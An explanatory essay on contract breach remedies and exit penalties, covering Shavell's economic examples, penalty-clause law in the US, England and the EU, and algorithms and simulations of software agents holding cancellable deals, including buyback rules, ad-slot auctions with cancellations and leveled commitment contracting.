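With low or no damages, the seller gives up when building would cost 60, which happens half the time, and the pair loses a gain of 40. With the very high penalty, the seller builds a machine for 200 that is worth only 100, which happens a fifth of the time. Each error costs the pair 20 on average. Having no damages does less harm when the price is higher. At a price of 75, for instance, the seller would build at a cost of 60 without any threat of damages, because doing so would still be profitable.

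Shavell shows that buyers and sellers can both prefer expectation damages to reliance damages when they sign a contract, because the price adjusts. At a price of 50 with reliance damages, the buyer expects to gain 13.5 and the seller 5.5. At a price of 75 with expectation damages, which are 25 at that price, the buyer expects to gain 20 and the seller 19. Once a breach looks likely, however, sellers oppose expectation damages and buyers favour them.

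A severe penalty would do no harm if the contract listed every event that mattered, because the contract would then excuse the seller whenever building was a mistake. Real contracts omit some of these events, and a moderate penalty lets the seller back out when one of them makes building a mistake, without anyone having to verify the seller's costs.

Expectation damages can still be too high for a seller who dislikes risk. In Shavell's example, a small toolmaker's failure to deliver would stop a car factory's production line. The toolmaker would refuse liability for the factory's losses or charge heavily for accepting it, so both firms may prefer a smaller penalty or a list of excuses. Polinsky (1981), in *Risk Sharing through Breach of Contract Remedies*, used a numerical example to show that expectation damages could plausibly waste as much as 20 per cent of welfare by putting risk on the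 wrong party.

Software agents have a further reason to prefer an agreed sum, because both sides can read it in the contract before they decide anything. Letia and Groza (2013), in *Automating the Dispute Resolution in a Task Dependency Network*, wrote formulas for each kind of damages in a simulated supply chain. If a consumer has agreed to pay 12 for something worth 15 to it and the supplier pulls out, expectation damages are 3. Reliance damages are zero, because the consumer has spent nothing. To predict either figure, the supplier needs to know the consumer's valuation or spending, and the consumer could gain by overstating them.

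### Spending too much, or too little, on preparation

Full compensation insures the victim, and insured people take less care. In Shavell's machine example, suppose the buyer can choose how much to spend on training staff and clearing space. The machine is worth 50 with no preparation, 100 if the buyer spends 5, and 150 if the buyer spends 50. Spending 5 is best for the buyer and seller together, with a joint gain of 39, compared with 34 for spending 50. Spending 50 costs an extra 45 for certain but adds 50 in value only if the seller builds the machine, which happens 80 per cent of the time.

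With a price of 70 and expectation damages, however, the buyer ends up with 25 after spending 5 and 30 after spending 50, whether they receive the machine or the damages. The buyer therefore spends 50.

In symbols, let r be the spending on preparation, v(r) the value of the machine, and G(v(r)) the probability that the seller builds it, which is the probability that its cost is below v(r). The joint gain is greatest where

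v′(r) · G(v(r)) = 1

At that point, one more unit of spending returns one unit on average. A fully insured buyer receives v(r) minus the price whether or not delivery happens, and so keeps spending until v′(r) = 1, as though delivery were certain.

A decommitment penalty can prevent this overspending because it doesn't grow with the amount the buyer spends. A penalty of 30 is the right compensation for a buyer who spends 5 on preparation. Under that penalty, a buyer who spends 50 gains 80 on delivery but only 30 if the seller leaves. After preparation costs, that buyer averages 20, while a buyer who spends 5 averages 25. This works only if the parties know the sensible level of spending when they sign. Edlin and Schwartz, in *Optimal Penalties in Contracts*, doubt that a seller will often know enough about the buyer's business.

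Rogerson (1984), in *Efficient Reliance and Damage Measures for Breach of Contract*, found that three common remedies still lead to too much investment when the parties can bargain after a breach. Specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires, did best, followed by expectation damages and then reliance damages. One reason reliance damages do so badly, according to Shavell, is that each extra unit the buyer spends makes breach more expensive for the seller, so the buyer overspends partly to prevent it.

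Rogerson found that people invest too little without an enforceable contract, a problem economists call hold-up. Shavell shows why with a seller who agrees to build a machine for 50, then finds that building it will cost 60, and owes no damages for backing out. The buyer has to offer more. If the machine is worth 100 to the buyer and the two split the gain equally, the price becomes 80. If the buyer had first spent 15 to make the machine worth 120, the price would have been 90, and the seller would have taken half the improvement. That improvement is worth 16 on average, but the buyer would keep only 11 and so doesn't spend the 15.

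Hold-up is the best argument for penalties larger than the loss. Edlin and Schwartz imagine American Airlines ordering 100 planes from Boeing when it will turn out to need either 150 or 50, with equal probability. The two firms split any gain from changing the order. Boeing can invest to make each plane $100,000 cheaper, which would save $10 million on average. Working their example through shows what Boeing keeps:

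- If American needs 150 planes, the investment saves $15 million. Boeing keeps $12.5 million, because American bargains away half the saving on the extra 50.
- If American needs 50, Boeing can deliver 50 and pay expectation damages on the rest. It then keeps the $5 million that it saves.

Boeing's average return is $8.75 million, less than the investment is worth, so Boeing invests too little. If the contract instead charges American a huge penalty for taking fewer than 100 planes, American has to bargain for its release. Boeing can then threaten to deliver all 100, which its investment has made $10 million cheaper. Having invested leaves Boeing $7.5 million better off in that bargain, and its average return rises to the full $10 million. American never pays the penalty, which only improves Boeing's bargaining position.

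### Asking for protection gives the buyer away

So far, the parties have chosen the penalty together to maximize their joint gain. A buyer with private information may not want that penalty. For example, a customer who must leave her flat on Saturday would like the removal firm to pay her $500 if it cancels. But if she asks for this, the firm learns how badly she needs the van and can raise its price.

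In Lars Stole's 1992 model, as Edlin and Schwartz explain it, a seller with market power cannot see how much each buyer values the goods, so it offers a menu on which better compensation for breach comes with a higher price. Only the buyer who values the goods most chooses full compensation. The others accept less in return for a lower price, and the seller then breaks its contracts with them too readily, because the compensation it pays is less than their loss. If a court insisted on full compensation for everyone, some buyers who value the goods less would drop out, even though the seller could have served them at a profit. Which harm is greater depends on how many such buyers there are, and courts can seldom find that out.

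### Whether cheap bargaining makes the penalty irrelevant

The parties can always agree to set aside a bad penalty. In the earlier example of the machine priced at 50, if damages are only 5 and building costs 60, the seller would rather pay 5 than lose 10. But the machine is worth 100 to the buyer, who can raise the price to 65, and both then do better than if the seller leaves. If damages are 175 and building costs 200, the seller would lose 150 by building, and the buyer would gain only 50 from delivery. Both are better off if the seller pays 70 to be released. Shavell concludes that when bargaining is free and always succeeds, the seller builds the machine only when it is worth more to the buyer than it costs to build, whatever the penalty is. The penalty then affects only who pays whom, and through that how much each side invests beforehand.

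He gives several reasons why bargaining may fail. One party may have to decide on the spot while the other is out of reach. The breach may result from an earlier mistake that nobody can undo. Or each side may know something the other doesn't. AI agents can reach one another at any hour and exchange offers in seconds, so they would mostly avoid the first problem, but the other two would remain.

Private information is the hardest of these to overcome. In the case with damages of 175, the buyer would accept anything above 50 to release the seller, who would pay up to 150. If the seller doesn't know the buyer's figure, the buyer can pretend that the machine is worth far more and hold out for 140. A seller who misjudges the bluff may refuse, and the pair ends up with a machine that cost twice what it is worth. Faster messages don't make the buyer's claim more believable. A buyer with a right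 to only 50, however, would have no reason to hold out for 140. Talley (1994), in *Contract Renegotiation, Mechanism Design, and the Liquidated Damages Rule*, argued on similar grounds that courts can make renegotiation more efficient by refusing to enforce penalties, because this discourages strategic behaviour.

### Penalties at an outsider's expense

Even a penalty that suits both parties can harm people outside the contract. Diamond and Maskin (1979), in *An equilibrium analysis of search and breach of contract, I*, modelled a market in which people meet at random and pair up for a single project. Well-matched pairs produce more, and people in a poor match can keep searching and leave if they find a better one. If damages exactly compensate an abandoned partner, two people leave their poor partners for each other only when all four people, taken together, gain.

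When two people leave poor partners to form a good match with each other, they also change everyone else's prospects, because the two stop searching and their former partners now have no partner. Where potential partners are scarce, each additional searcher makes it easier for others to find someone, and compensatory damages lead to too little searching. Where they are plentiful, people who search while they already have a partner make it harder for those without one to find a match.

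Diamond and Maskin also explain why a pair would choose damages above the loss. When a newcomer draws one partner away, the newcomer and the leaver equally split their gain minus the damages. If the damages rise by 10, each of them gets 5 less, and the abandoned partner receives 10 more. The original pair is therefore 5 better off at the newcomer's expense, provided the new match still goes ahead.

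Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton based a theory of monopoly on this idea in 1987. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* give a simple example. A buyer values one unit of a good at 1, and the incumbent seller can make it for 1/2. A rival may appear later, with a cost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Without a contract, a rival whose cost is below 1/2 enters and sells at 1/2, just undercutting the incumbent. If no rival enters, the incumbent charges 1. The buyer therefore gains 1/2 half the time, or 1/4 on average, and will sign any contract with a price of 3/4 or less.

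Let the price be 3/4 and the penalty d. The buyer will switch only if the rival's price plus d is no more than 3/4, so the rival can charge at most 3/4 − d and enters only if its cost is below that. The incumbent collects d if the rival enters and earns 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 if not, so its expected profit is

d(3/4 − d) + (1/4 + d)/4 = 1/16 + d − d²

This is largest when d = 1/2. The rival then enters only if its cost is below 1/4, although entry is efficient whenever that cost is below 1/2. The incumbent loses 1/4 when the buyer leaves, so the penalty is twice its loss. The gains below follow from the same formulas.

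| Arrangement | Buyer | Incumbent | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Price 3/4, penalty 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Price 3/4, penalty 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.031 | 0.594 |

The buyer is no worse off, and a slightly lower price would leave both the buyer and the seller better off than with no contract. The rival loses more than the two of them gain, because the penalty keeps out some firms that could have made the good at a lower cost.

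Spier and Whinston (1995) replied in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* that this result does not, on its own, survive renegotiation. Suppose the rival's cost is 0.4, which is too high to enter against a penalty of 1/2, but it offers the good at 0.45 anyway. The incumbent earns 0.25 if it holds the buyer to the contract and 0.28 if it cuts the penalty to 0.28, so it cuts the penalty. The buyer then pays a total of 0.73 instead of 0.75, and the rival makes a profit. A rival that foresees this has no reason to price much below 1/2, so the high penalty extracts nothing from it.

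But the problem returns if the incumbent can also invest. Each reduction in its own cost raises the profit it would lose if the buyer left, and so raises the minimum payment it will accept to release the buyer. The rival then has to charge less to win the buyer. The incumbent therefore gains from cutting its costs even when the rival will end up making the good, so it spends too much on cutting them. Spier and Whinston's result requires the rival to have market power. If several rivals compete the price down to cost, they have no profit to extract, and the buyer and the incumbent choose an efficient penalty.

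Landeo and Spier (2015), in *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism*, had people play these roles in a laboratory. The good cost the incumbent seller 1,300 to make and the rival either 100 or 600, and the seller could choose a penalty of 100, 500 or 1,000. When nobody could renegotiate and only the rival knew its cost, theory predicted a penalty of 1,000, which shuts out the rival whose cost is 600. Renegotiation made the lowest penalty more common, as predicted. Contrary to the theory, most sellers asked for less than predicted when renegotiation was impossible, and sellers still took money from rivals when it was possible. Sellers who could impose a division without anyone's consent chose the highest penalty, so the others had probably held back because they expected an unfair offer to fail.

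Renegotiating with one buyer is also easier than renegotiating with thousands. Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017), in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, studied markets in which no single customer determines whether a rival can survive. They found that an incumbent in such a market profits from using breakup fees to keep out even a more efficient rival, and that consumers gain from a ban on the fees. However, Martimort, Pouyet and Tregouet, in *Contracts as a barrier to entry*, found that an incumbent who cannot see how much the buyer values its service may favour entry, because the prospect of entry helps it sort buyers.

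### What the law does to a chosen penalty

American law stays close to the rule that a penalty should equal the loss. For sales of goods, section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets the parties fix damages in the contract, known as liquidated damages, only at an amount that is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual harm and the difficulty of proving it. An unreasonably large sum is void as a penalty. Section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law, has much the same test for contracts in general. Goetz and Scott (1977), in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle*, traced courts' strict scrutiny of such clauses back more than five centuries. If a court voids a clause, the injured party can still claim the loss it can prove.

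A program that maximised only the signatories' joint gain would often choose a penalty that passes this test. In Sandholm and Lesser's two-party example, the best penalties equalled each side's average loss. The $80 penalty in the house move would also pass if the firm does refill three Saturdays in four. A program that also tried to take money from outsiders would choose Aghion and Bolton's penalty of 1/2, which a court that knew the figures should refuse to enforce.

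Boeing's useful penalty would also fail under this rule. Edlin and Schwartz object that the size of a penalty doesn't reveal its purpose. They also find it odd that a judge may force someone to perform by threatening a heavy sanction, while the parties may not write an equally heavy one into their own contract. They would abolish the rule and leave courts to strike out penalties that result from fraud, exploit one side or keep out competitors. This would be harder for judges, who would have to work out what a clause is for.

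English law partly relaxed its rule against penalty clauses in 2015. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi*, the Supreme Court held that a clause is a penalty if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation. In a case decided with it, *ParkingEye v Beavis*, a motorist who overstayed a free two-hour limit had to pay £85, although the car park's operator had suffered no direct loss. The operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other drivers. An optimiser therefore has more freedom in setting decommitment penalties in England, where courts are more likely to enforce one meant to protect investment. A charge meant only to tax a rival would be harder to defend, and competition law might also apply.

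The English rule also covers only sums payable on a breach. If a contract gives the customer a right to leave for $80, leaving is not a breach, so the rule doesn't apply to the $80. Courts look at the substance of a clause and not its label, but the designers of a program that drafts contracts would still have good reason to make it word penalties as exit prices. Some American courts make a similar distinction. In *Minnick v Clearwire* (2012), Washington's Supreme Court treated an internet provider's early termination fee as an alternative way to perform the contract.

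European Union law does not let the parties set the penalty for many consumer purchases. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, someone who buys from a business online or by phone usually has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. The period runs from delivery for goods and from signing for services. The consumer may have to pay for return postage, for damage from handling the goods more than a shop would allow, or for any part of a service already supplied at the consumer's request, but there is no other penalty. Since June 2026, businesses that sell through a website or app have had to provide an online function for withdrawing, which makes the right easier for agents to use.

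The seller has no matching right, so an optimiser can still set the seller's penalty and the price, but these may not be enough. In the two-party example, a buyer's penalty of zero leads to the best decisions only at a price of 33.3, and at that price the seller would be better off without a contract. Sellers are likely to charge every customer more to cover those who withdraw, or to favour deals that the right excludes. The right does not cover custom-made goods. It also does not cover hotel rooms, car hire, leisure services or the transport of goods if booked for a particular date. The woman's van falls under that last exception, so in the EU her $80 would stand unless a court found it disproportionate under the separate rules on unfair terms.

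### The objection that a promise is more than a price

All these calculations treat a contract as a choice between performing and paying. Many people think a promise also creates a moral duty to keep it. The removal firm planned its Saturday around the woman's word, and on this view she wrongs it by leaving to save money, even if her payment covers its loss. Shavell cites Kant, W. D. Ross and the legal scholar Charles Fried among the writers on whether promises are morally binding, and says most legal scholars regard breach as in some sense morally bad.

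Shavell replies that people mistake what was promised. Suppose a carpenter agrees to make a desk worth $1,000 to the customer, and the cost unexpectedly rises to $1,500. The contract mentions no exceptions only because listing them would have taken time. If the two had discussed this case, they would have excused the carpenter in return for a lower price. A carpenter who pays full compensation instead of building the desk is therefore doing what both would have wanted. By the same reasoning, Shavell accepts that it is immoral for a carpenter to pay $100 to escape making the desk when it would cost only $500.

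The reply is most convincing when the contract states an exit price. The removal firm agreed that the woman could leave for $80, so she keeps her word if she leaves and pays. The reply is less convincing when a court has to work out what the parties would have agreed. Some customers pay for certainty, and money is a poor substitute for missing wedding photographs. Expectation damages also let the party who leaves keep the whole gain from the breach, whereas a customer with a right to performance could demand a share.

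The defence also assumes that the victim is compensated. Shavell notes that suing often costs more than it is worth, and it usually would for a $600 van booking. Someone who cancels without paying, knowing that the firm will never sue over $200, cannot defend the breach by arguing that it would have been efficient with full compensation.

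## Agents that hold many cancellable deals: algorithms and simulations

When penalties are low, an agent can cheaply make commitments it doesn't intend to keep. It can book ten removal firms for the same Saturday as easily as three. Each booking then works as an option, because the agent can wait to see which firm suits it best and cancel the others for a small sum.

### How many sellers to reserve

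The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent needs one job done, and many sellers could do it. What each seller would really cost the agent, including extras and inconvenience, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The agent learns the figure only after making a reservation. It reserves n sellers, keeps the cheapest and pays a penalty k to leave each of the others. The cheapest of n sellers costs 100/(n + 1) on average, so the agent's expected cost is

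100/(n + 1) + k(n − 1)

A second reservation lowers the average cost of the job from 50 to 33.3, a saving of 16.7. A third saves another 8.3, and a ninth saves only 1.1. The agent adds reservations as long as the next one saves more than k. The table assumes that each abandoned seller really loses 10, for example because it turned away another customer.

| Penalty k | Sellers reserved | Agent's expected cost | Abandoned sellers' loss after the penalty | Cost to everyone together |
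|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 2 | 43.3 | 0 | 43.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 72 | 90 |

With a penalty of 1, the agent reserves nine sellers and abandons eight. It pays 18 on average, compared with 50 for a single reservation. But the eight abandoned sellers lose 72 in total, so the combined cost to the agent and sellers rises from 50 to 90. A penalty of 10 makes the agent bear a seller's whole loss, so the number of reservations that is best for the agent also minimizes the combined cost. A penalty of 20 is too high, because it deters the agent from making a second reservation that would save it 16.7 and cost a seller 10.

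Sellers who lost eight bookings out of nine would soon change their terms. They would probably raise their prices or sell the same slot several times over, so customers who book only one firm would face higher prices or overbooking because others book nine.

Holding a deal that an agent may well leave can be useful, as the second reservation at a penalty of 10 shows. Sandholm and Lesser describe several cases. An agent can accept a batch of tasks before it knows whether it can find subcontractors, and leave if it can't. It can sign a contract that loses money on its own, hoping to win a second that makes the pair profitable. It can also bid without first checking that it could honour all its outstanding bids if they were all accepted. That check often takes up much of a contracting program's computing time. In each case the agent passes some of its risk to the other party, so the practice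 is worthwhile only if the penalty covers that party's loss.

The penalty of 10 works well because every seller in the example loses exactly 10. When losses vary, a rule can tie the payment to the actual loss. The US Federal Communications Commission sells radio licences in auctions that run for many rounds. In some, a bidder may withdraw a leading bid but must pay the shortfall if the licence later sells for less. Someone who withdraws a bid of $10 million owes $3 million if the licence then sells for $7 million, and no shortfall payment if it sells for $12 million. A company that wants licences in two neighbouring regions can therefore bid for both and drop one if the other becomes too expensive, as long as it covers any shortfall. The rule is weakest when prices are rising, because a bidder can then hold the leading bid for a few rounds and expect to withdraw for free. The rule also depends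 on a public resale price. Without one, a removal firm would have to convince the customer of what it earned from the refilled Saturday.

### Sellers who cancel for a better offer

Sellers can also hold deals they expect to cancel. Airlines sell more seats than they have and compensate the passengers they turn away. Websites may sell advertising space up to a year ahead, and a site that has promised a slot for $1 would want to cancel if someone later offered $1 million. Computer scientists use the term "buyback problem" for the question of when to cancel. In *Selling Banner Ads* (2008) and *Selling Ad Campaigns* (2009), Babaioff, Hartline and Kleinberg worked out how well a seller can do without any forecast of future offers.

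In the simplest version, the seller has one slot and receives offers one at a time. It must accept or reject each offer immediately and cannot return to a rejected one. It can cancel an accepted offer by paying the customer a fixed fraction f of that offer's value. The researchers compared the seller's final payoff with that of a seller who knew every offer in advance, took only the highest and paid no fees. They looked for a rule that keeps the ratio of the second payoff to the first low for every possible sequence of offers.

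The obvious rule, switching whenever a new offer covers the old one plus the fee, can fail badly. With a fee of 20 per cent, the seller would drop an offer of 100 for anything above 120. If each new offer is just over 20 per cent higher than the last, the fee takes almost all of the increase at every switch. After ten switches the slot is worth 619 to its latest buyer, but the seller keeps only about 100 after paying the fees.

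Babaioff and colleagues' rule asks for a larger improvement before switching. Let r be the factor by which a new offer must exceed the current one. The final buyer's offer is at least 1/r of the highest offer, since the seller would otherwise have switched. Each cancelled offer is less than 1/r of the one that replaced it, so all the cancelled offers together come to less than 1/(r − 1) of the final one, and the fees come to less than f/(r − 1) of it. The highest offer is therefore at most

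r(r − 1)/(r − 1 − f)

times what the seller ends up with. A low r leads to too many cancellations, and a high r makes the seller turn down good offers. The best choice is r = 1 + f + √(f(1 + f)), and the worst-case ratio is then 1 + 2f + 2√(f(1 + f)). Babaioff and colleagues proved that no rule without an element of chance can guarantee a better ratio.

With a fee of 20 per cent, the rule requires a new offer to be 1.69 times the current one. On the sequence where the obvious rule failed, the seller would switch three times instead of ten and keep about 402.

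Ashwinkumar and Kleinberg (2009), in *Randomized Online Algorithms for the Buyback Problem*, found the best randomized rule. The seller sets a series of price levels, each a fixed multiple of the one below, with a random starting point. It rounds every offer down to the nearest level and makes a simulated switch whenever a new offer is at a higher level. Each simulated sale then has some chance of becoming a real one, and that chance is higher the closer the offer is to its level. Because of the rounding, a long run of tiny improvements can't make the seller spend all its money on penalties.

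The figures below come from the formulas in the two papers.

| Fee, as a share of the cancelled offer | Required factor r, without chance | Worst-case ratio, without chance | Worst-case ratio, with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 1.69 | 2.38 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 2.37 | 3.73 | 2.19 |
| 100% | 3.41 | 5.83 | 2.68 |

The last column assumes that the offers don't depend on the result of the coin flip. If whoever sends the offers can see and respond to the seller's choices, randomizing gives no advantage over the fixed rule. Bidding agents that watch which offers a site accepts could do this.

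The guarantees improve as the fee falls, and with no fee the seller does as well as one who knew the future. But they apply only to the seller's payoff, so a 10 per cent fee looks better in the table than a 50 per cent fee even if each cancellation ruins a campaign on which the advertiser has already spent half its value.

The same rule and guarantee apply to a seller with many different slots if each customer wants only one. If customers want different quantities, no deterministic rule can guarantee any fixed share of the best payoff unless every order is small enough relative to total supply. In *Buyback Problem*, Ashwinkumar (2010) extended the analysis to sales that must satisfy several sets of restrictions at once. *Online Resource Allocation with Cancellations* (2022) describes how an advertising exchange could use such methods to limit cancellations and weigh their harm against immediate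 revenue.

### Bidders who hope to be paid off

All these guarantees treat each offer as a plain fact about what the slot is worth to the customer. Customers who know the rule may change their bids, and some may bid only because they hope the seller will cancel. Four researchers at Harvard and Google designed an auction to deal with this. Constantin, Feldman and colleagues (2008), in *An Online Mechanism for Ad Slot Reservations with Cancellations*, assume that a cancelled advertiser loses a fraction α (alpha) of what the slot was worth to it, mostly through wasted preparation. The seller chooses a second number, γ (gamma), the minimum raise over an existing bid. The auction works as follows:

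1. An advertiser arrives, names the slots that would suit it and makes a bid. The seller answers at once.
2. If the seller can fit the newcomer in, moving earlier advertisers between slots that suit them if necessary, it does so.
3. Otherwise, the seller finds the lowest bidder whose departure would make room. If the new bid is at least 1 + γ times that bid, the newcomer takes the place.
4. The advertiser who loses its place receives a fraction α of its own bid.
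5. At the end, each remaining advertiser pays the lowest bid with which it would still have kept a slot. If a slightly lower bid would have earned it a cancellation payment, the seller deducts that payment from the price.

The paper gives a small example with slots a and b and a minimum raise of 50 per cent. The payments below are calculated with α set to 25 per cent.

| Bidder | Bid | Slots wanted | Result |
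|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a or b | Wins slot b and pays 3.75 |
| 2 | 4.4 | b | Gets a slot, later loses it and receives 1.10 |
| 3 | 10 | a | Takes bidder 2's place, wins slot a and pays 6.60 |
| 4 | 7.5 | b | Gets nothing, since replacing bidder 1 would take a bid of 9 |

When bidder 3 asks for slot a, the seller can move bidder 1 to slot b if it cancels bidder 2's deal. Bidder 3 pays 6.60 because that is 50 per cent more than bidder 2's bid. Bidder 1 could have bid as little as 5 and still kept its slot against bidder 4. A bid just below 5 would have earned it a cancellation payment of nearly 1.25, so it pays 5 less 1.25, or 3.75.

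An honest advertiser can't lose by taking part, because if the seller cancels, the payment exactly covers the advertiser's loss. This is close to reliance damages in contract law. The researchers also proved that bidding one's true value is never worse than bidding less. Bidding more can be profitable, however, because the seller pays more when it cancels a higher bid.

In any auction that pays people for losing, someone with no use for a slot can bid in the hope of a cancellation. Constantin and colleagues call such bidders speculators and proved that all of them together can earn at most α/γ times the total value of the best possible allocation. If α is 25 per cent and a new bid must be at least double the old one, so that γ is 1, the limit is a quarter of that value. The limit follows from the minimum raise, because each cancelled bid is at most half the bid that replaced it and so the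 cancelled bids for a slot can't add up to more than the last winning bid.

A well-informed speculator can get very close to the limit. Suppose one real advertiser is about to bid 100 for a slot. The speculator first bids 1.56, 3.13, 6.25, 12.5, 25 and 50 under six different names, each bid replacing the one before. The advertiser then replaces the last of them. The six bids add up to about 98, so the speculator collects about 24.6. Under the auction's pricing rule, the advertiser pays the full 100, whereas it would have paid nothing as the only bidder. The seller also gains, keeping about 75 instead of nothing, so it has little reason to keep the speculator out.

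The scheme depends on a good forecast. If the advertiser bids only 90, less than double the speculator's last bid, the seller rejects the bid and the advertiser doesn't get the slot. The speculator wins a slot it can't use, pays 50 for it and gets back about 12 from its five cancelled bids, a loss of about 38.

Constantin and colleagues also proved worst-case guarantees for the auction as a whole. With α at 25 per cent and γ at 1, the winners' total value is at least a sixth of the best possible, provided nobody bids below their true value and the speculators as a group don't lose money. If everyone bids honestly, the guarantee rises to half. The seller's revenue is at least a quarter of what it would earn from the same bids in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a standard design that charges each winner for the value others lose because it took part. Typical results may be much better, but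 the one-sixth guarantee no longer holds if speculators misjudge the market so badly that they fill the slots themselves.

An earlier version, *Online Ad Slotting With Cancellations* (2008), examines in more detail how speculators might behave. They sometimes gain by deliberately winning a slot. With ten slots, nine advertisers bidding 100 and a tenth bidding 1, speculators do better by pushing up the price of all ten slots and paying for the one that no advertiser takes from them. In other cases no set of bids is stable, because someone can always do better by changing theirs. Speculators can also be useful if they know every bid in advance and advertisers arrive from lowest bid to highest, because the most profitable false bids then keep out exactly the advertisers who shouldn't win.

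Paying cancelled advertisers more can make the seller lose money. Constantin and colleagues considered a payment based on the lowest bid that would have kept the slot. Suppose the first advertiser bids 1 and the second bids 100, with the same α and γ. The first would have needed to bid 50 to keep the slot, so it would receive 12.5. The second pays only 2, so the seller loses 10.5. For future work, the researchers suggest letting each advertiser pay extra for a larger cancellation payment, or for a rule that makes that advertiser harder to replace.

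### Leaving and re-signing without end

In the advertising models, one seller cancels while everyone else waits. When many agents can cancel contracts with one another, each cancellation frees an agent to sign a new contract, which may lead to more cancellations. There is much less theory about such markets, so researchers have mostly studied them by programming agents and letting them trade.

*Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents* (Andersson and Sandholm, 1998) studied short-sighted agents, which accept any change that makes them better off immediately. It compared several systems of exit penalties with one another and with binding contracts, and recorded welfare, computing time and how often agents signed and left contracts. Exit penalties produced significantly better results than binding contracts of the same type, while the differences between the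 penalty systems were small. But some of the systems allowed agents to leave and re-sign contracts forever.

Such a loop can start from ordinary price differences. Suppose firm A is moving one customer for $500 and firm B is moving another for $600. Firm A and firm B's customer both gain by signing with each other at $550. Firm B and firm A's former customer then sign with each other, perhaps at $480. Firm B is now getting $480 while its former customer is paying firm A $550, so those two gain by signing with each other at $515, and the process can start again. A penalty of $20 wouldn't stop either swap. The firms and customers keep changing partners without lowering the total cost of carrying out the moves.

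Andersson and Sandholm found that penalties prevent endless loops if they rise according to a single clock shared by the whole market, because leaving a contract eventually costs more than anyone could gain from it. Penalties that rise on a local clock don't guarantee this. If the clock restarts with each contract, for instance, agents that keep signing new contracts always face the low opening penalty. It also makes sense for a penalty to rise as the date approaches because late cancellations are harder to fill, as when a removal firm loses a Saturday booking on the Friday before. But such a penalty falls most heavily on people who get bad news late.

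The same two researchers widened the comparison in *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000). They compared short-sighted agents with agents that used game theory to look ahead, and self-interested agents with agents that cared about total welfare. They also varied how agents met and set prices, and how penalties started and grew. In every setting the best penalties were low but above zero, so exit penalties did better than both binding contracts and free exit. Welfare depended less on the exact penalty when the agents looked ahead.

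They also found, to their surprise, that when penalties were low, selfish short-sighted agents reached higher welfare faster than cooperative short-sighted ones. This may be because a cooperative agent rejects any step that immediately lowers total welfare, even if it would make a better arrangement possible later. A selfish agent takes the step if it profits, and the partner it abandons then looks for a better deal.

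### Letting agents choose the penalty

In these simulations, the market's designer set the penalties. An and Lesser also tested what happens in a larger market when agents choose the penalty themselves. Each simulated market had between 2 and 20 contractors, each with one task to hand over, and between 2 and 20 contractees who could do one task each. Doing the task would cost a contractor between 50 and 100 and a contractee between 0 and 50. The program repeatedly paired a random contractor with a random contractee. The contractor proposed a price, and the contractee accepted or refused. Each contractor had between one and eight chances to propose. An agent that already had a contract had to leave it to sign another.

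The researchers compared seven ways of setting the penalty and generated 100 random markets for each combination of conditions. They divided the total cost of completing all the tasks by the lowest possible cost, so a perfect result is 1.

| How the penalty is set | All agents short-sighted | All agents forward-looking | Each agent assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor proposes it with the price | 2.16 | 3.11 | 2.78 |
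| No penalty | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.78 |
| Fixed at 10 | 2.62 | 3.57 | 3.25 |
| Fixed at 20 | 2.53 | 3.57 | 3.26 |
| Fixed at 40 | 2.65 | 3.63 | 3.36 |
| 10% of the price | 3.36 | 3.57 | 3.52 |
| 30% of the price | 2.54 | 3.55 | 3.17 |

The proposed penalties did best in every column, and having no penalty did worst. Without a penalty, agents left contracts four times as often as with a penalty of 10. A penalty of 40 did slightly worse than one of 20 because agents tended to stay in the first contract they signed, even when the match was poor.

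An and Lesser call this last method bargaining, but for the short-sighted agents a formula set the penalty, making it higher when the price was lower. A contractor whose cost was 80 would attach a penalty of 25 to an offer of 40 and 12.5 to an offer of 60. The short-sighted contractee looked only at the price. The first column therefore mainly shows that this formula, which protects a contractor's cheapest deals, did better than six cruder rules. The result for forward-looking agents is better evidence for letting agents choose the penalty. Forward-looking contractors searched through whole-number prices and penalties for the offer with the lowest expected cost, and forward-looking contractees considered what they might earn later. As their chances ran out, these contractors offered higher prices and lower penalties.

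In a separate test, seven contractors with identical costs competed for seven contractees, each contractor using a different method. Among short-sighted agents, the contractor that proposed its own penalties had an average cost of 40.2, compared with 43.7 for the one with a fixed penalty of 20 and 65.3 for the one with no penalty. A likely reason for the higher cost without a penalty is that contractees could drop that contractor for free whenever a rival offered slightly more.

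Looking ahead made the agents worse off as a group. The total cost was 3.11 times the minimum when all of them looked ahead and 2.16 times when none did. Short-sighted contractees accepted any offer that paid more than their costs, while forward-looking ones held out for better offers and often missed useful deals. Markets of short-sighted agents produced 27 per cent more contracts per contractor. Yet when both kinds of contractor competed in the same market, the forward-looking ones had lower costs, whichever strategy the contractees used. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each contractor does better by looking ahead, but everyone's tasks cost more when all agents do it. When forward-looking contractors expected twice as many chances to trade as they got, their cost ratio fell by 6 per cent.

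An and Lesser also began using negotiated penalties to allocate cloud computing resources, and they describe the early results as encouraging.

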